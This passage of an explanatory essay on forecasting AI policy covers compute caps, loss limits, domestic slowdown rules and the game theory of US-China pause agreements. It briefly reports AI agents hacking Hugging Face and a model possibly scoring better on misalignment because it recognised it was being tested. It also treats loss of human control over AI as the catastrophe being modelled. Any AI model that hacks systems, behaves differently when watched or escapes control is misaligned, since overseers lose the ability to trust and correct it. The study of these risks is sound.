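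They tested part of the theory on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that the developer trained with the same methods, so *A* is fixed and only compute varies. If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of compute should be a straight line, with the same slope for both families. Fitting one shared slope to 30 data points gave an R² of 0.906 (1 is a perfect fit). The points level off at the top, possibly because Meta trained its largest model on no more text than its smallest. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon nearly three times as long.

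This is decent evidence for the first assumption, though it covers only two model families and most of the time horizons are inferred from benchmark scores. It doesn't support the second assumption, because comparing models that share their algorithms can't show what produces better algorithms. That question matters more for estimating the effect of a law.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which they extended at the final year's growth rate. This produces the four-year delay, from 2029 to 2033, for one-month tasks at 50% reliability, and a seven-year delay at 80% reliability. Harder milestones are delayed more because less of the progress toward them happens during the years of fast growth before about 2028. A law limiting compute would also delay later milestones more. If it took effect in 2028, it would greatly delay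 a milestone due in 2032 but not one due in 2028.

The delays are longer if the levelling-off in the data is real. A curve that allows for it fits slightly better than a straight line, with an R² of 0.972, and gives a delay of seven years instead of two for one-week tasks at 50% reliability.

The slowdown in this forecast comes from a company's budget. Investors who lose confidence cut compute for both training and experiments, whereas a law might restrict only large training runs. Training compute and experiment compute would then no longer grow at the same rate *g*, and the rule that half the compute growth means half the progress would no longer hold.

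### Researchers made of compute

The derivation has no term for labour, so it excludes a *software-only intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems do the research and improve algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model holds only until such an explosion begins. Adding human researchers changed their result only slightly: halving the growth of compute then cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding AI researchers could make a larger difference, because the calculation used the growth of OpenAI's staff, 1.6-fold a year, and a company can multiply AI researchers much faster than it can hire people.

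This may already be happening, since METR thinks that AI's own contribution explains most of the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders can't check it properly. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

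Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes less of that acceleration to AI than METR does. When researchers become more productive, their company has good reason to buy them more compute, which also speeds up research. Counting this extra compute separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favours regulations that restrict research compute.

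His calculation uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If a law halves research compute and labour stays the same, progress slows by 27%. A tenfold cut slows it by about 65%, and fully offsetting that would take 6.6 times as much labour. A company with AI researchers could add labour by copying them, but the copies need chips to run on. If the law counts those chips as research compute, the company has to choose between running more AI researchers and running their experiments.

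### What researchers could find under a cap

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations used to train two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3. He estimated how many operations the original experiments for each innovation used and how powerful the hardware was, then counted how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps.

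A cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations, and so would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. The researchers who introduced the transformer trained all their models on a single machine with eight older chips. Nine of the 36 innovations used almost no operations, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and could be shown to work without training a whole model. Some of these nine still needed a lot of hardware to test, so a cap on operations and a cap on chips would stop different innovations.

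Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks it is probably worth giving up some speed for safety, concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with legal and other measures. He expects caps to matter more over time because algorithmic innovations are using more compute. Among those that use a significant amount, the compute used has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and by 2028 the typical one would need roughly 10²⁴ operations and 1,000 H100s. Caps at those levels may slow progress, but they would be a tenth to a hundredth of what developers used to train leading models in 2025.

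He may understate the effect of a cap, because he counts only the experiments in published papers. This leaves out failed attempts, later tests at larger scale, and innovations inside closed companies, which may need far more compute. However, researchers under a cap would use their compute more carefully and look for ideas that need little compute to test, which would weaken the cap's effect. He also counts every innovation equally, whether it saved 2% of compute or 90%, so "half the innovations" can't be converted into half the progress.

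Barnett's finding conflicts less with that of Whitfill and colleagues than it seems to. If half of the innovations are still possible under a very strict cap, cutting experiments has a weak immediate effect, which corresponds to a low λ. The long-run effect depends on λ/β, which could still be high if each improvement makes the next only slightly harder to find. A modeller who accepted both results would use roughly the third row of the table, where the freeze causes a delay of about four years.

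A cap on training runs would also reduce the gains from innovations that help more at larger scale, such as the transformer. According to figures from Davidson's reviewer, the transformer's efficiency advantage over older networks grew with the 0.18 power of training compute, so holding runs to a hundredth of their expected size would reduce it by a factor of 2.3. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that gains are smaller when compute is fixed, but thinks the usual estimates exaggerate them only a little, because companies probably compare each new model with one from a few months or a year before. In his invented example, an annual gain of about threefold shrinks to 2.5-fold. With that figure, reaching the milestone under the simple spending freeze would take 5.5 years instead of 4.8.

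Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. A limit on chips wouldn't prevent anyone from filtering web pages more carefully, but it would restrict companies that use AI to generate their training data. No experiment used more than 10¹⁹ operations, so the proportions may be quite different in the largest models.

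### Small runs at the frontier

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). This bears directly on laws about compute. Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) adds that the total includes the later stages of training, and worries about international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. A commenter replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more.

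California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models count as frontier models. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, gives the fullest account of Kaplan's reasoning. He thinks a developer that placed no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without ever training a model above the threshold. Since June, Anthropic has been asking for a threshold of 10²⁵.

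If legislators turned the threshold into a ban on runs above 10²⁶ operations, models below that limit would face no immediate delay. Once developers reached the limit, training compute would stop growing, but experiments would continue and algorithms could still improve threefold a year. In the earlier example, a developer already at the limit would need 6.3 years for its thousandfold gain, compared with 2.7 without a ban. This delay is much shorter than the one in the bottom row of the table, for a freeze on all spending.

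Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and later training all consume it. Rough arithmetic supports him. At 10¹⁸ operations per dollar, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million, while Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. Even dozens of such runs would account for a small part of that total. If the rest pays for the work that produces better algorithms, a law that limited total research compute could slow algorithmic progress considerably, while a law that limited single runs would not cover most of that work.

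### Limiting results instead of compute

Kaplan published his figures in reply to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who in November had proposed a different kind of limit, based on *pretraining loss*. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. As Kaplan (2026) describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each laboratory would promise not to cross common limits on loss and other measurements until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

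In a compute-based model, a developer can get round a cap on operations, *C*, with a better algorithm, because loss falls with effective compute, *A* × *C*. Under a limit on loss, a better algorithm only brings the developer to the limit sooner, so no improvement in pretraining moves the milestone closer while the limit holds.

Kaplan's main objection is that developers can also improve models after pretraining through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, and the loss figure doesn't reflect these gains. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model, and allowed o3. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses while their scores rose from 130 to about 140.

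He also thinks the measure is easy to manipulate. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a developer could let the number get worse at almost no cost. A limit on pretraining alone would also push laboratories towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models, which he considers more dangerous. He cites misalignment scores for four recent Claude models as evidence, which improve from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. 机器之心 notes his caveat that the largest model was the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which could explain its better score.

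Forecasting when a limit on loss would start to constrain developers is also difficult. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, OpenAI would take more than two years to reach a limit set 0.05 below the current level. At the new rate, it would take less than four months. Capability scores have not sped up nearly as much, so a modeller can't use the old relationship between loss and capability to convert the limit into a level of capability.

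Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of finished models' general capability, their ability to evade monitoring and the share of AI research they do. He also supports a cooling-off period, in which a company waits a few days before letting a new internal model work on AI capabilities. Davidson's reviewer found this kind of delay missing from the takeoff model. The wait would hardly slow research when each generation of AI takes months to build the next, but if that time fell to a week, the wait could nearly double it.

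## Domestic rules that slow AI development, simulated

A company can adopt a cooling-off period of a few days on its own. In the summer of 2026, people at AI companies began asking for a way to slow the whole industry, and about a week later forecasters were simulating slowdown rules in a timeline model.

### From an open letter to a model input

The request came in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that employees of the leading AI companies published in July. The signatories warned that automated AI research could produce systems that no one could understand or control, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Pacing* means controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability.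 The signatories didn't ask any company to slow down now. More than 1,200 people had signed by 29 July, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Kaplan and Pachocki, who later disagreed about limits on pretraining loss, both signed.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that prevention can keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, discusses five of them, including a speed limit to prevent full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build ever better successors.

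The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published on 5 August, sets out four rules that the US government could impose on American companies. For most of them, it includes example values, which a modeller would need to simulate the rules.

The forecasters also had to change their model to simulate the leading AI's training run explicitly. Earlier versions left out the time a company needs to retrain its AI with newly discovered algorithms, so each discovery improved the leading AI at once. Now a better algorithm has no effect on that AI until the company has used compute to train a new version with it. This change made the simulated takeoff somewhat slower even without regulation. If a law takes compute away from AI development, the next AI now arrives later, and so does the faster research it would have made possible.

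The AI Futures Project plots the resulting capability curves using Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median parameters. Economist Li Gan's smaller model from November can be solved on paper and shows where the delays come from.

### Gan's capability equation

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models the takeoff period of a single company. Capability is an index that runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at top-expert-dominating AI. It rises at the rate

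φ × (*x* × *K*)^ε.

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share it spends on capability research. φ is the productivity that the company's current AI adds to research, and it grows tenfold over the takeoff period. The elasticity ε determines how strongly research speed responds to compute. Gan sets it to one half, so quadrupling research compute doubles research speed.

If a rule cuts the research share of compute from 50% to 10%, research compute falls fivefold and progress becomes about 2.2 times slower (the square root of 5). But total compute in this model doubles every six months regardless of the rule. A fivefold increase takes about 2.3 doublings, so after about 14 months the company has as much research compute as it had just before the rule took effect. It is still behind schedule, because without the rule it would have had five times as much by then.

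The effect of a compute cut on software progress is uncertain. Tadepalli's formula has an exponent of 0.45 on compute, so the cut makes progress 2.1 times slower. The exponent could be lower if experiments that need little compute matter as much as Barnett's count of innovations suggests. With an exponent of 0.25, the same cut would make progress only 1.5 times slower.

### A pause

The simplest of the four rules bars companies from improving their frontier models, including unreleased ones. A regulator could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. In Gan's equation, *x* drops to zero and capability stops rising. In practice, some progress would continue. The AI Futures Project thinks companies might stockpile training data for later and their staff would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing models. It regards a pause as a stopgap until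 the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

A pause delays early milestones more than late ones. If it starts at Automated Coder and lasts twelve months, the next small gain in capability arrives twelve months late, but top-expert-dominating AI arrives only 5.2 months late. The delay shrinks because the company's compute quadruples during the pause, so research resumes at twice its previous speed.

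### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The second option lets training continue with less compute. Companies must use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers, which keeps revenue coming in, and at least 25% for safety research. They must publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions. This spares auditors from judging whether an experiment is really about safety, which is often unclear. A company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors.

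That leaves 5% for capability research. The AI Futures Project assumes that useful findings from the safety work are worth another 5%, which makes the effective share 10%, as in the example above. Gan chose the starting share of 50% as an illustration, and the result depends on it. A company that had been spending 30% on capability research would slow down by a factor of only 1.7.

Under Gan's equation, these values lengthen the takeoff period from 18 months to about 28. Nearly all of the extra time falls in the lower half of the capability range. By the midpoint, the regulated company's total compute has grown 17-fold. A tenth of that is 59% of what an unregulated company would use for research at the same capability, so progress at that point is only about a quarter slower.

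The AI Futures Project considers this the wrong pattern. Its forecasters think extra months are most valuable late in the takeoff, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research.

### A nine-month lag on research models

Under the third option, companies may use AI in their research only if the AI finished training at least nine months earlier. The amount of compute stays the same, but φ now reflects the productivity of an older model. The faster models improve, the more productivity a company loses by using one from nine months ago, so this rule mainly slows late progress. The AI Futures Project found this pattern in its simulations, where the lag allowed faster progress than the minimum shares at low capability and slower progress at high capability.

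The table applies Gan's equation to these three rules. Times are in months from Automated Coder. At the midpoint of the index, AI makes research about three times as productive as at Automated Coder.

| Rule | Midpoint | Top-expert-dominating AI | Time spent in the upper half |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.1 | 18.0 | 2.9 |
| Twelve-month pause at the start | 21.1 | 23.2 | 2.1 |
| Research share cut from 50% to 10% | 24.5 | 28.2 | 3.7 |
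| Nine-month lag | 19.6 | 25.6 | 6.0 |

The minimum shares cause the longest total delay, but they add less than a month to the upper half, while the lag adds about three months. The pause shortens the upper half.

The lag also has a political advantage. Someone who doubts that AI research will ever speed up much should expect the rule to have little effect, and so has less reason to oppose it. The main difficulty is enforcement, because auditors would have to decide whether what an AI system is doing counts as research.

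A government could also reduce *K*, the total supply of compute. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the slowdown ending of the *AI 2027* scenario. That ending involves the Defense Production Act, a US law that gives the president powers over industry. Halving a company's compute would slow its progress by a factor of 1.4, and with compute doubling every six months, the company would be back to its old level of compute six months later.

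The effect on published dates also depends on when a rule begins. The AI Futures Project's forecasters agree on aggressive pacing from roughly the Automated Coder milestone onward, but disagree about whether it would be clearly good to start now. A rule that starts earlier also delays Automated Coder itself, but lengthens the takeoff period less than a rule that starts at that milestone.

### A cap on assessed risk

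The fourth option is a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's probability of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would cap that probability at, for example, 1% a month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best rule if the assessors are competent, because a company with strong evidence of safety could then move quickly. It also considers this the easiest rule to abuse, because a hostile government could pressure the assessors to punish a particular company, and companies would press them for low estimates.

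To simulate a cap, a modeller needs an equation for risk as well as one for capability. Gan models the catastrophe, an irreversible loss of human control over AI, as a monthly hazard:

(*h* + *k* × pace of progress) × e^(−*S*).

The term *h* is *state hazard*, the danger of operating a model of a given capability for another month. The term with *k* is *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. Slowing down adds months of state hazard but doesn't change the total step hazard, which depends on how much capability the company gains, not how fast. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows through safety research and protects every later model. An increase of 0.69 in *S* halves both hazards.

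Whether a slowdown reduces risk therefore depends on what researchers learn during it. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares that delay the end of the takeoff by a year raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company operates dangerous models for longer with no better protection. A lag that uses up a year raises it by 16.8 points.

A cap makes the company slow down whenever the hazard would exceed the limit. At full speed, the hazard in Gan's scenario climbs from 0.5% a month to a rate that would mean a 70% chance of catastrophe within a month. The limit is 4.9% a month for the industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. An unregulated company would cross it in month 13, when capability is only about 35% of the way up the index. All of the delay from the cap comes after that point, which is where the AI Futures Project wants it.

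The delay from a risk cap is much harder to forecast than the delays from the other rules. Because a cap fixes the level of risk, the dates depend on how well safety research goes. Under minimum shares, pauses and lags, the success of safety research changes the risk but not the dates. Gan sets the cap so that it causes a one-year delay if safety research is as productive as in the main scenario. The delay grows to 25 months if research is half as productive, and to 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A forecaster who expects Congress to pass a risk cap therefore has to estimate how quickly researchers will make AI safer in order to predict a date.

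The assessors' starting estimate matters just as much. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If assessors instead put it at 5%, the lower of the median answers AI researchers have given in surveys, the hazard would peak at about 4.4% a month. This is below the limit, so the cap would cause no delay.

### Judgments and derived numbers

Several of the numbers in these simulations look like measurements but are guesses, or follow from guesses.

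| Number | Origin |
|---|---|
| Takeoff period of 18 months at full speed | AI Futures Project, judgment |
| 75% risk of AI takeover at full speed | AI Futures Project, judgment |
| 40% risk with a good cap in place | AI Futures Project, judgment |
| One year of affordable delay | AI Futures Project, judgment about a rival's catch-up time |
| Research share of 50%, elasticity of one half | Gan, illustration |
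| Cap of about 1% a month per company | Derived from the 40%, assuming three companies |
| A month of safety research removes 8.3% of later hazard | Derived by Gan from the 75% and the 40% |
| Cap of 1.6% a month per company | Derived by Gan so that the delay is one year |

The AI Futures Project offers the 18 months, 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. The 1% cap is only as reliable as these inputs. Spreading a 40% risk evenly over three companies and 18 months gives about 0.95% a month for each company. But the cap is meant to prolong the takeoff, and if the takeoff lasts 30 months, the same 40% allows each company only about 0.6% a month.

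The 8.3% figure is the least reliable, because nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. Gan derives it by treating the safety-case regime as a twelve-month pause in which compute stays fixed, then calculating how productive safety research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. The result expresses the forecasters' optimism about safety research in different units, so it isn't independent evidence that a slowdown would work.

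The 18-month takeoff period could also be badly wrong. In the forecasts that Gan cites from the AI Futures Project's model, the median takeoff period ranges from 9 to 18 months, and the 90th percentile from 3.6 to 15.5 years. However, the estimated delay grows proportionally less than the takeoff period. If takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, cutting the research share to 10% delays its end by about 13 months instead of about 10.

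### Promising safety and a deadline together

American legislators would want any slowdown to end before a rival overtook the United States. Gan represents this as a deadline that allows no capability level to arrive more than twelve months late. The question is whether a regulator can guarantee both the deadline and the cap.

With no safety knowledge, the final model in the scenario has a state hazard 57 times the limit, so researchers would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to meet it. If the company put all of its compute into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the work would take at least 17.2 months. The takeoff can last at most 30 months, which is 18 months at full speed plus the 12 months of delay allowed. If research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the safety work would take longer than 30 months, and no rule could meet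 both the hazard limit and the delay limit.

Gan also constructs a policy that keeps them, provided research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The company puts all its compute into safety research for the first twelve months. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original full-speed path exactly a year late using 12.5% of its compute instead of 50%, and the other 87.5% goes to safety. At the minimum productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. If the regulator can rule out productivity below the assumed level, a milder version of the policy reduces that loss to 4.1%.

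The policy works because knowledge gained from weak models protects against strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes obsolete as capability rises, the required productivity exceeds the level Gan assumes. The calculation also assumes that companies obey the rule and keep buying chips at the old rate, although a company with no customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for them.

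### Whether a pause speeds up what follows

Critics of pauses argue that stopping research creates a backlog of possible progress. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, a forum post from 2023, expresses this argument in equations. As in Epoch AI's 2023 model, spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency together have to reach a threshold, which here marks the start of explosive progress. If a pause slows software progress, higher spending and better hardware have to make up the difference, so more software improvements remain undiscovered when developers reach the threshold. AIs working as researchers then find these improvements very quickly. Developers will also have built larger computers for training, which can run more copies of these AIs.

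The post illustrates this with faster spending, which has a similar effect to a software pause. If developers use up the available room for spending three times as fast before the takeoff, the peak speed of progress rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. When the model includes the extra AI researchers, the peak rises from 24 to 52. Most of the effect therefore depends on the assumption that a hundred times as many copies of an AI researcher produce ten times as much research. The author chose several parameters arbitrarily, spent 33 hours on the work and describes the speeds as more illustrative than predictive. The model also leaves out safety research that people could do during a delay.

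One commenter replied that the room for extra spending grows with the world's stock of AI chips. They meant this as an argument for spending quickly now, but it also makes a pause look worse, because developers would have more unused chips to draw on when it ended.

Gan's equation produces the same rebound. After a twelve-month pause, the company crosses the upper half of the capability range in 2.1 months instead of 2.9. A pause at the start still lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points if safety research achieves nothing, because the company spends less time operating the most dangerous models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises that probability. The benefit of an early pause depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, because people have less time to notice problems, the rebound could cancel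 the benefit.

Another reply to the 2023 post questioned the premise, arguing that technical limits determine the speed of a takeoff only if nobody is controlling it, and that a pause might give governments that control. The rebound in Gan's model occurs because the company returns to a 50% research share as soon as the pause ends. If the regulator instead holds the share at 12.5% after research resumes, the company takes the original 2.9 months to cross the upper half, and top-expert-dominating AI arrives 12 months late instead of 5.2.

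## International agreements to pause, simulated

The twelve-month limit on an American slowdown does not apply if China also stops. The AI Futures Project's plan for a joint slowdown delays superintelligence by ten years.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. It narrates a slowdown year by year, in the style of *AI 2027*, but its authors call it a recommendation, not a prediction. Without an agreement, companies in the scenario would in 2030 build *superintelligence*, AI that is better than the best humans at everything and also faster and cheaper. But the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They let AI improve gradually until it matches top human experts in 2035, pause there, and resume in 2040, when superintelligence arrives.

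The agreement therefore delays superintelligence by ten years, but it may delay top-expert-dominating AI by only five, since that would otherwise have arrived by 2030. Moving a whole forecast back by ten years would misrepresent the scenario.

The starting dates already look late. The 2030 default is the median forecast of Thomas Larsen, who led the project, and Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he expected superintelligence sooner. The group's November date for automated AI research is two years before governments sign any agreement in the scenario.

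Life in the scenario changes extremely fast, although Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the proposal as "slow everything down". According to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, governments cap growth at one doubling a year, and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

The authors put the probability of Plan A, or something like it, at 5–20%. By August, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Kokotajlo had raised his own estimate from 15% to 18% and lowered his probability of a race with no slowdown from 30% to 20%. The remaining 62% includes slowing down for a few months, sabotaging China's programme and shutting AI development down altogether.

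An 18% chance of a ten-year delay hardly changes a median date, but it matters more for later dates. If a full-speed forecast gives a 90% chance of superintelligence by 2035, allowing for Plan A reduces this to 74%. Kokotajlo cites roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

### Why two countries can wait longer than one

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that American companies lead Chinese ones by about six months, so a US government that wants to keep the lead can slow its own companies by only a few months. A complete halt could last somewhat longer, for reasons given below in the discussion of Gan's model. If both countries stop, the lead stays the same however long the halt lasts.

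This works only if each government can check on the other. In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the scenario, describes how they would do it. The two governments take joint control of the few factories that make AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them to data centres that the other side's inspectors can audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of all chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Rodriguez and Cox report that verification would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

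The hidden chips are one reason not to wait much longer than a decade or two. Alexander also expects any such agreement to collapse eventually, and better chips and algorithms to make it possible to train dangerous AI on hardware too small for inspectors to find. The ten-year delay is therefore partly a guess about how long an agreement can last.

### How long a follower needs to catch up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines when such an agreement could hold. The leading country follows the capability equation from his domestic model. The follower starts six months behind, and its capability rises at the rate

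own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability).

The follower's own research speeds up as its compute grows and its AI improves. The second term is *diffusion*, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Diffusion closes a fraction δ of the gap each month, and Gan puts δ at 10.6%.

If the leader stops, diffusion slows down as the gap closes, because there is less left to learn. In a simplified version where own research proceeds at a constant speed *a* and the gap is *G*, the catch-up time is

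ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*) / δ.

If the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up, the formula implies that about 80% of its initial progress comes from diffusion. The follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months but needs more than eight for the second half. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would close the whole gap in six months.

The 12-month figure is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, which also put the lead at four to eight months. Gan works backwards from these numbers to the strength of diffusion, so the model provides no independent evidence about how much China learns from American companies. The implied share is 94% with a four-month lead and 58% with an eight-month lead.

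In Gan's simulations, an unrestrained race between the two countries has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the probability falls to 29%. If both pause for 12 months, it is only slightly lower, at 27%. But a joint pause can last longer, which reduces the probability to 7% after 24 months and 2.3% after 36.

These figures assume that the first country to complete the takeoff also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the other country's AI remains dangerous until its own takeoff is complete, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe.

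Domestic rules also rank differently when a follower is racing the leader. The cap on assessed risk raises the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, and the lag on research models raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, which gives the follower time to catch up when AI is most dangerous.

### What monitoring is worth

Each country can gain by cheating on a joint pause. Gan assigns a value of 2.5 to each country if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances while the other keeps pausing, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without inspections, each country does better by advancing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

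If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts its own programme and the cheating country gets only 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

"In time" means before the follower has caught up. If this response window lasts *w* months and inspectors would discover cheating at a monthly rate *m*, the chance of discovery within the window is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32% when *mw* = 0.383. Reaching that chance requires a monthly rate of 0.032 for a 12-month window and twice that rate for a 6-month window.

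Monitoring at rate *m* reduces each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Since cooperation yields a payoff 1.5 higher than racing, neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383/(1.5/27), or 6.89 months, to deter the follower. If the follower could catch up faster, the monitoring needed to deter it would reduce each country's payoff by more than the agreement adds.

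### Why the window shrinks

During the pause, both countries stop capability research but continue to add chips, so compute keeps doubling every six months. The capability gap stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more compute for its own research and catches up faster.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Discovery rate needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
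|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time passes the critical value of 6.89 months. At month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would get 0.70 from cooperating, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing.

The date is very sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If the cost halves, the agreement can last through month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the agreement can't begin. The date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if development restarts two months after cheating is discovered, or if compute doubles every three months.

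The countries can make the agreement last longer by requiring the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by 32%. He applies the same percentage cut to the risk that governments expect under cooperation, which makes the agreement more valuable and cheating less tempting. The critical window then falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement lasts until month 25.5.

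Agreement is harder when the rivals are more evenly matched. A follower that has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and neither country would pay for that much at the original cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

Plan A's pause lasts five years, much longer than 18.9 months, but compute grows more slowly under it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes growth of 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year from 2034, compared with 0.6 in Gan's model. With growth of 0.2 and the same initial catch-up time of 12 months, the window would stay above 6.89 months for about four years.

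However, Plan A requires companies to publish their research, partly so that other countries can reach the frontier, so rivals may be equally advanced by 2035. A secret advance would then put a cheating country ahead immediately, and the response window would be the time that country needs to build a decisive lead. If this takes 12 months at the start of the pause, Gan's agreement lasts 12.4 months. With Plan A's slower compute growth, the same formula gives about two and a half years, half the planned pause. Cheaper monitoring could make the agreement last for the full pause, but nobody knows what monitoring would cost on the scale Gan uses.

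### What the agreement model leaves out

Gan chose the payoffs himself and acknowledges that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, though they matter a great deal. Greater fear of AI does not always make a longer agreement possible. The game assumes that governments see a 40% risk of catastrophe in a race and a 10% risk under cooperation. If they believed the 80% and 2.3% from his simulations, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than respond to cheating with such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart would not be credible for six months, and the agreement could hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%, cooperation would be worth less and the agreement would last 0.1 months.

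The model also counts losing the lead during the pause as a strategic defeat. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches top-expert-dominating AI first because its research is much faster once it resumes. The follower therefore benefits from cheating only if a temporary lead is useful in itself.

The model also does not estimate whether governments would sign a pause agreement. Even when cooperation can hold, racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race will race too. Forecasters have to supply that probability themselves, as Kokotajlo does with his 18%.

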